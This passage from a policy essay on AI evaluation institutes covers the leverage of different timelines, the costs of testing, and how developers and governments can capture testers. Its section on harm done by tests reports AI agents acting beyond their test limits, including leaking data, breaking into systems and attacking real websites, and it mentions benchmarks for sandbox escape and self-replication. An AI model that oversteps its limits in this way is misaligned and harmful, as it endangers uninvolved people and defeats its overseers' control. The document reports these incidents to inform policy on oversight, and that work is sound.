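Someone certain of a fast takeoff should therefore pay for securing model weights and for general defences before expanding evaluation. They would still have good reason to keep enough testers to check safeguards and support alignment research, but much less reason to fund a large institute that mainly produces warnings.

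### Which timelines offer the most leverage

Forethought studied a similar choice, between preparing for AI that arrives soon and for AI that arrives later. It compared three scenarios, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A strategy's leverage is its expected impact if a given scenario happens, leaving aside how likely that scenario is.

The leverage of work to prevent an AI takeover is the reduction in the chance of a takeover multiplied by the value of the future without one. Forethought estimates that this future would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario, mainly because a very early transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. It estimates that the future would be 55–90% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 scenario, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence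 by 2045.

Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario. The 2027 scenario offers more leverage only if the researcher could reduce the risk there by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points. If the researcher also thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely, this threshold doubles to between 2.6 and 3 points.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would pass the first of these tests and should concentrate on short timelines. It advises funders to concentrate on longer ones. If little time is left, talent is the main constraint, because money can't quickly create good projects or train people to run them. With about ten years, funders can build organisations, and later they may be able to pay for large amounts of AI labour. Forethought calls the note rough and is less confident than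 usual in its methods and conclusions, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The distinction between money and people is more reliable, because it depends mainly on how long training takes.

The date of a takeoff is separate from its length, but Forethought expects the two to be loosely linked. AI can improve through better software, better chip designs or the production of more chips. Software improves fastest and will probably be automated first, so an early takeoff is likely to be fast. If each improvement is difficult, AI will both arrive later and advance more slowly afterwards.

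For evaluation, this analysis suggests treating money and staff differently. Warnings are most useful in a slow takeoff, which is more likely on the timelines where Forethought thinks money has the most leverage. A new institute also needs time to turn its budget into a working team. Governments can therefore spend generously on evaluation without giving up much that would have helped in a fast takeoff. They should be much more reluctant to hire someone who could do good alignment or security research immediately, especially if they think takeoff is a year or two away.

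This division of labour has limits. Forethought points out that postponing some of the work aimed at longer timelines has drawbacks. It also notes that people who prepare for short timelines form a research community that can turn to other problems if AI arrives later. A small team of testers could likewise work on safeguards now and produce warnings later if takeoff proved slow.

### The rising cost of thorough tests

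Testing is becoming more expensive. Cottier (2025) estimated in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that a thorough and timely evaluation of new AI abilities might cost millions of dollars a year. Models often do better with a larger computing budget, so a tester who wants to measure a model's full ability has to pay for long attempts.

Meanwhile, the price of a given level of ability is falling quickly. Cottier found that the cost of running models that reach a fixed benchmark score, such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. He was unsure whether this would continue.

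Suppose a test uses $1 million of computing. If prices fall ninefold in a year, the same test will cost about $111,000 next year, and if they fall 900-fold, it will cost about $1,100. A government could save most of the money by waiting, but by then attackers could afford the same ability. The main reason to pay for the test now is that it shows what many people will soon be able to do cheaply.

More recent work supports Cottier's concern. AISI warned in July 2026 that developers and policymakers who rely on low-budget tests may underestimate what models can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). It also found that raising the compute limit changes how fast the best models appear to be improving. Tests with too small a budget could therefore mislead a government about both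 the danger of a single model and the speed of a takeoff.

Testers can save some of the money by being more selective about which tests they continue. AISI has released a tool, optstop, which continues a test where the results are still uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough. Suppose a tester plans 20 attempts at each of 90 tasks, or 1,800 attempts in all. If 60 of the tasks have given the same result every time after five attempts at each task, stopping those 60 there would avoid 900 attempts, half the total.

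But stopping after repeated failures can be dangerous if a single success matters. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. Testers looking for a dangerous ability need to allow more failures before stopping than testers who only want to rank models.

Security adds another cost. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR and used up a substantial amount of its computing credit. In May, others searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it increased its spending on security. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, examined the wider risks of giving outside testers access to frontier models. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, some evaluators may keep their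 access indefinitely after they stop needing it, because there are no standard procedures for withdrawing it.

Money can cover most of these costs, so they add little to the objection when a government is paying. They are harder on small nonprofit testers, which need good security even if they test few models. Several small testers could share a secure facility, but an attacker who broke in would then reach all of them.

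### Harm done by the tests themselves

In August 2026, AISI disclosed a test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the test was part of a comparison of two simulated networks, in which AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only the vigilance of individual people had prevented harm.

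The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice it until 28 July, when its security team detected unusual data leaving a test system. AISI hadn't noticed sooner because it had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the test as it ran. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI accepted that it had assessed the risk of giving agents internet access when models were weaker, and had been too slow to reassess it.

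AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had added safeguards. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume that week, about nine weeks after the discovery. AISI had:

- tightened its control over agents' internet access;
- introduced monitoring of tests as they run, meant to flag or block actions outside their limits;
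- reviewed the design of its tests and test environments, on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions.

Several AISI teams did the work, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. If 20 people spent half their time on it for nine weeks, it took 90 person-weeks of skilled work, or about two years of one person's time. Nine weeks is longer than the six-week takeoff considered earlier. An institute that had a similar accident at the start of such a takeoff might not resume its most important tests until it was over.

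Other testers had accidents that summer. After break-ins by Claude models, which it disclosed on 30 July, Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks. Reuters reported on 31 August that the tests had resumed with new safeguards. OpenAI described a test by the security company Irregular in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website because somebody had mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet. Irregular also paused the tests.

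These warnings did not prevent further accidents. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports three incidents in October in which agents in an alignment test involving another organisation, Trajectory Labs, tried to exploit Epoch AI's site. The agents did not reach any private data. A new institute should therefore make secure test environments one of its first purchases, even if that delays its first results.

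The accidents don't show that the world would be safer with fewer outside testers. Developers run similar tests, and the summer's most serious incident, the attack on Hugging Face, began in OpenAI's tests. In *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier says no available system can prevent models from misinterpreting instructions in this way, but testing their cyber abilities is still essential.

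AISI also learned from the incident. In September it reported on a new test that looks for similar behaviour in simulations, and GPT-6 Astra showed this behaviour more often than earlier OpenAI models. Still, the people AISI's agents targeted had never agreed to take part in an experiment. The knowledge gained is a good reason to continue testing, but only in a sealed environment.

### Tests that could make models more dangerous

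A good test of a dangerous ability could also help a developer improve that ability. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. A simulated network built to test hacking, with automatic scoring, provides both the task and the score, so a developer could use it to train a model to hack better.

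Elicitation creates a similar problem. In November 2024 AISI offered rewards for new tests and for agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and work through many steps. A scaffold that brings out a model's full ability for a tester will do the same for an attacker. Criminals can also use AISI's finding that models do better at cyber tasks with larger budgets.

The usual reply is that developers would improve these abilities anyway. Hacking relies on many of the same skills as ordinary programming, which companies have strong commercial reasons to teach. Companies also build their own training tasks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after the summer's incidents, and that some were still waiting for manual review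 or better monitoring. A company with its own collection of such environments would gain little from one more.

This reply is convincing for hacking and for the leading companies. It is weaker for abilities with little commercial value, such as a model's ability to escape from a test environment or copy itself to other computers. AISI has introduced a benchmark for each, SandboxEscapeBench and RepliBench. Developers have less reason to build training tasks for these abilities, so an outside test could add more to what they already have. A small developer with few training tasks of its own would also gain more from an outside test than Anthropic or OpenAI would.

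Testers can avoid most of the problem by keeping the tasks secret and giving developers only the results. A company can learn from a score that its model can escape from a test environment, but it does not get thousands of scored attempts to train on. Secrecy also hinders replication, so institutes should reserve it for tasks that would be useful as training material. They can still publish general software such as Inspect, which does not contain the dangerous tasks.

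## Capture by developers and governments

A tester can refuse to give its tasks to a developer only if it doesn't depend on that developer. A tester is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it tests or answers to instead of the public's. The idea comes from the study of regulators. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and then shape it for their own benefit. Outsiders can easily miss capture because a captured tester may still employ able people and publish accurate scores.

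### Corruption and shared outlook

Most capture is probably less deliberate than a tester knowingly trading a result for money, a job or a favour. People who work with a company every week pick up its vocabulary, come to like its staff, and start to share its sense of which risks matter. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) argues that financial regulators leaned towards the banks' view partly because they identified with bankers, looked up to them and knew them socially. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, so rules against conflicts of interest may not prevent it.

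An evaluator who agrees with a developer has not necessarily been captured, because both may be right. One check would be to give the same anonymised evidence to testers who regularly work with a company and to equally qualified people who don't. If the regular testers were consistently less worried, they might have absorbed the company's outlook.

Research on AI companies' influence over policy also suggests that bribery is a minor part of the problem. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts. Fifteen named agenda-setting (influence over which issues people discuss), 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academics, nine information management, and seven cultural capture through status. These counts reflect experts' concerns and don't measure how often companies succeed.

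### Five routes to capture

An evaluator that charges developers has a reason to avoid results that would lose it the next contract. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends charging them because evaluators deserve a fair market price for their work, as in older industries. Apollo turns down work if the pay depends on the outcome, and it accepts no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. These rules stop a developer from buying a particular result, but a developer that dislikes its results can still hire a different evaluator next time.

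**Voluntary access.** Free access is also a form of payment. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free tokens from them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that withdrew this access after a dispute could therefore disrupt much more than the next evaluation. Barnes, who founded METR, lists free access among METR's conflicting incentives in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*.

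**Movement of staff.** Testing organizations recruit from developers and lose people to them. Barnes explains that METR has to compete with the leading companies' pay for staff who might otherwise work there. A tester may go easy on a likely future employer. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts who later joined a company they had rated inflated its ratings before they moved, but not those of other companies. Nobody has done a similar study of AI testers.

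Developers choose which benchmarks to feature when they launch a model. Being featured brings a benchmark's makers attention and perhaps donors, so they have a reason to build tests that developers like. Developers can also pay for a new test, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath.

**Control over publication.** METR did its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found, and that nobody should describe the work as an audit. By the spring of 2026, METR could publish without the companies' approval, although the companies could still redact material.

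Confidentiality also limits discussion within a testing organization. Under the rules in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only researchers directly involved learn about the most sensitive unreleased models, and they refer to those models by codename. This reduces leaks but leaves fewer colleagues who could challenge an overly favourable judgement.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

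Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a very hard mathematics benchmark with secret problems. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 25.2% on the benchmark. The previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, which also reported o3's score. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support, though earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

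In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many contributors had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing this. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role publicly, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before o3 launched.

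The two accounts differ on what Epoch AI could have told the mathematicians. Besiroglu blamed the contract, but the later statement says Epoch AI was free to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company. Both accounts can be true if the contract only forbade naming the company. In that case, Epoch AI could have told the mathematicians the most important fact, that an AI company was the sponsor, before they agreed to take part.

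Epoch AI made several changes:

- It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly.
- It prepared 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.
- It put a permanent notice on the benchmark's results page that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

The 50 problems are a weaker safeguard than they first appear. Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still own and see the questions. A company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them. Besiroglu also described this set as if it already existed, while Epoch AI's lead mathematician said it was still in development.

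None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was genuine, though he could not vouch for it until Epoch AI had run its own test. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. That version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December and probably used less computing power, so there is an innocent explanation for its lower score.

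Access to a private test can help a company even if it never trains on the problems. Its researchers can run the test whenever they like to choose between experimental designs, while rivals see only an occasional final score. Researchers with access can also identify faulty questions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Before then, a developer who could read the problems was better able than its rivals to distinguish a model's mistakes from errors in the test.

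Epoch AI set up a later benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, differently. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation, paid for it. The problems are public and no mathematician has solved them, so there are no secret solutions to sell. Epoch AI charges for the programs that check answers, but promises to offer them to everyone on the same terms. It still works for developers, and its *Our funding* lists paid projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Readers can now take those ties into account, which they could not do in November 2024.

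### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. The agencies had originally charged investors instead. Moody's began charging issuers, the organisations whose bonds it rated, a few years before Standard & Poor's did so in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) reports that while only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too. It raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it high fees or had low credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

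The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, and later downgraded 83% of those given that rating in 2006. The commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, along with competition for market share, too few staff and weak public oversight. It also blamed flawed computer models, which changing who paid would not have fixed.

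### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after flight-control software, acting on faulty sensor data, repeatedly pushed their noses down.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. It also criticised the FAA's use of Boeing employees as its representatives, because they worked for the company they were supposed to check. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of these employees said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

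These findings involve more than one kind of capture. An employee who fears losing their job is under direct pressure, while a manager who sides with the company against the agency's own engineers may sincerely believe that the company knows best.

### Where the comparison with AI testers fails

Banks needed high ratings because regulations and investment rules stopped many investors from buying securities without them. Few AI developers need a good result from an outside tester to sell a model, so they have less reason to shop around for a lenient one. That could change as Illinois's audits begin or if the US framework in practice works as a licence.

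METR charges developers nothing, and none of its staff work for the companies it examines. The closest AI equivalent to Boeing's FAA representatives is a developer's own safety team, which judges whether a model is ready for a launch that its employer wants. Outside testers exist partly to correct for this conflict of interest. A captured FAA gives up its power to refuse to certify an aircraft. AISI has no power to block a model, so its capture would mainly deprive ministers of honest advice.

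In one respect, AI testing is more vulnerable than either industry. Thousands of securities defaulted within a few years, so anyone could see that the ratings had been too high. Catastrophes caused by AI models are so rare that a lenient tester could look accurate for years. If one model in 50 is dangerous, a tester that passes every model will be right 98% of the time.

### Political control of the US centre

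Governments, like developers, can benefit when testers keep quiet about what they find. A government may want to protect an industry it has promoted, hide a failure, or keep a useful weakness secret from other countries.

*White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (Gil, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the US centre to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was to last while the administration carried out the president's new executive order on AI. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally and to work with other agencies.

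Officials had a reasonable argument for some secrecy. They worried that models like Claude Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that attackers might learn from a detailed report which model to use. But officials could have withheld the dangerous details and let the centre publish other reports. The administration completed the order's testing framework in August, but the centre was still publishing nothing in November.

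Cairncross had reportedly gained influence over the centre before the pause. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited him and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about six months before October to help manage it. The three senior officials due to move from the centre to the White House would report to the two men. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made this necessary.

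In August members of Congress started asking why the centre's reports had stopped. By November the centre still had no permanent leader, and it had been told to report informally to the White House, according to two anonymous former officials cited in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Critics feared that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

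Developers and governments could both capture the testers. IFP recommended giving the centre autonomy along with a direct line to the White House. If the official who receives the testers' warnings also decides what the testers may publish, outsiders can't tell whether the official ignored a warning. An informal arrangement is worse, because there are no written rules on which instructions the testers have to follow.

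The public evidence shows that political officials could silence the centre within days, but not that anyone altered a finding. Outsiders have had little success in finding out more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents about the testing framework. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and the office had made an agreement with it in September.

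Developers may not have wanted this outcome. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre a week before news of the pause. A company gains little from a favourable result it can't show anyone, so developers and politicians may want different things from the same tester.

### Why capture is so damaging to option value

A captured tester, like access that a developer can withdraw, may be reliable only until it finds a serious problem. The credit analysts inflated ratings only for their future employers, and a tester that failed as rarely could have a good record and still be useless in an emergency.

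The worked example shows how likely capture can be before building stops making sense. An independent institute was worth 23.8 on average. Suppose a captured one produces no gain at either takeoff speed but still costs 10 and causes the same false reassurance. It is worth −15 in a slow takeoff and −25 in a fast one, or −21 on average. If *c* is the probability of capture, building is worth

(1 − *c*) × 23.8 + *c* × (−21) = 23.8 − 44.8 × *c*

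This reaches zero when *c* is about 0.53. If a captured institute causes twice as much false reassurance because it plays down every alarming result, the limit falls to about 0.43. A government can therefore be right to build evaluation capacity despite a substantial risk of capture, though it should spend heavily to reduce that risk.

The calculation leaves out the harm a captured institute does by taking the place of an independent one. Unlike a government with no institute, a government with a captured one believes it already has what it needs, as do the donors and legislators who might have paid for a better one. The captured institute also employs scarce specialists, and developers can tell anyone else who asks for access that they already work with the official tester.

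If outsiders take two years to recognise the capture, and a replacement then needs 17 months, as AISI did, before it can run several exercises at once, the government goes without a trustworthy tester for almost three and a half years. In a fast takeoff, nobody would have time to discover the capture.

Reform can be just as slow when everyone relies on the existing system. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that taking back all the work it had delegated to manufacturers would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Issuers still pay for most credit ratings, long after the 2008 financial crisis exposed the conflict of interest.

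### Safeguards for independence

#### Money that developers don't control

The best evidence for pooled funding comes from an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions.

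An AI testing fund could work the same way. Developers would pay a levy, and an independent body would choose the tester for each model and order some repeat tests. The Gujarat scheme changed several things at once, so a fund that copied only payment from a central pool might achieve less. Repeat tests are also harder to arrange for a model than for a factory chimney, because the developer has to grant access twice.

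Until such a fund exists, testers have to write their own rules.

| Tester | Money from developers | Other ties |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None, and no gifts from employees of frontier AI companies | Free tokens and access; a donation from AISI; a small contract with the European AI Office |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees that don't depend on the result | Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of its evaluations |
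| Epoch AI | Fees for particular projects, which it discloses | Some investments in AI and chip companies |

METR's rules are the strictest of these, and they appear to have become stricter. Barnes described an earlier policy under which METR was open to gifts from developers' employees, apart from senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. But METR still depends on developers for tokens, access and information. Refusing money can't remove these ties, but METR says it will disclose them in its assessments.

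METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's risk reports while using the company's models for free, which is some evidence that its ties to developers have not silenced it. Its government ties need watching as well. If ministers cite METR as an independent check on AISI, they should mention that AISI is one of METR's donors.

Philanthropic funding also makes testers dependent. One foundation, Coefficient Giving, provided about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations to Epoch AI for which it discloses amounts. Relying on a single funder with no stake in the results is safer than relying on a developer, but that funder could still close most of the organisation by changing its priorities. A tester would be more secure if no single source provided more than about a third of its income.

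#### Legal access and the right to publish

A legal right of access would protect testers from developers that punish criticism by withdrawing their models, but it would not protect testers from a government that controls them.

For public institutes, a right to publish matters more. A law could require the US centre to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days. An official who withheld something for security reasons would have to sign a written explanation and send the full report to the relevant congressional committees. This would keep sensitive details from attackers while making a blanket pause like the one in June illegal. The law could also give the director a fixed term, so that a president could not replace them just for delivering bad news.

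#### Waiting periods between jobs

A waiting period would make it harder for a developer to reward a lenient tester with a job. It would also make testing less attractive to the people institutes most need, unless they were paid while they waited. If 25 testers left for developers each year and an institute paid each of them six months of a $250,000 salary, it would spend about $3.1 million a year. AISI could afford that more easily than the US centre, which has a much smaller budget.

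An institute could bar recruits who come from a developer from evaluating their former employer for a year or two. That would address the legitimate worry about Collin Burns's past at Anthropic without excluding experienced people. A waiting period wouldn't prevent a shared outlook, since recruits bring their views with them. Hiring some testers from fields such as aviation safety and medicine would help more with that.

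#### Several testers, and who chooses among them

Competition between testers can reduce capture or worsen it. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied the growth of Fitch, the third large credit rating agency. As Fitch gained market share, the other two agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. Issuers had more agencies to choose from, which gave them more leverage over the agencies.

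Suppose five honest testers each have a 20% chance of missing a particular danger, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer can hire all five and publish only the most favourable report, the chance that at least one misses the danger is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the developer has to publish all five reports, the danger stays hidden only if every tester misses it, and the chance of that is about 0.03%. Real testers use similar methods and make similar mistakes, so the true figures would be closer together, but letting the developer choose which report to publish would still make the public more likely to be misled.

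#### Licensed private verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Governments would set the goals, and the regulators would compete to find good ways of meeting them. The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators are a narrower version of the idea.

Private verifiers could grow faster than a government department and pay salaries closer to those at AI developers. A verifier with many clients would also depend less on any one of them. But developers would be paying the people who judge them, as bond issuers paid credit rating agencies before 2008, and a developer free to choose its verifier would have a reason to pick a lenient one. The threat of losing its licence would deter a verifier from leniency only if the licensing agency could recognise poor work, and the agency would need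 some experienced testers of its own to do that.

A licensing agency would also give politicians a new way to pressure verifiers, since they could threaten to revoke the licence of any that embarrassed them. The law would need to list the grounds for revoking a licence and let the verifier appeal to a court. It should also assign verifiers to developers at random, so that developers can't choose lenient verifiers and officials can't steer favoured companies towards them.
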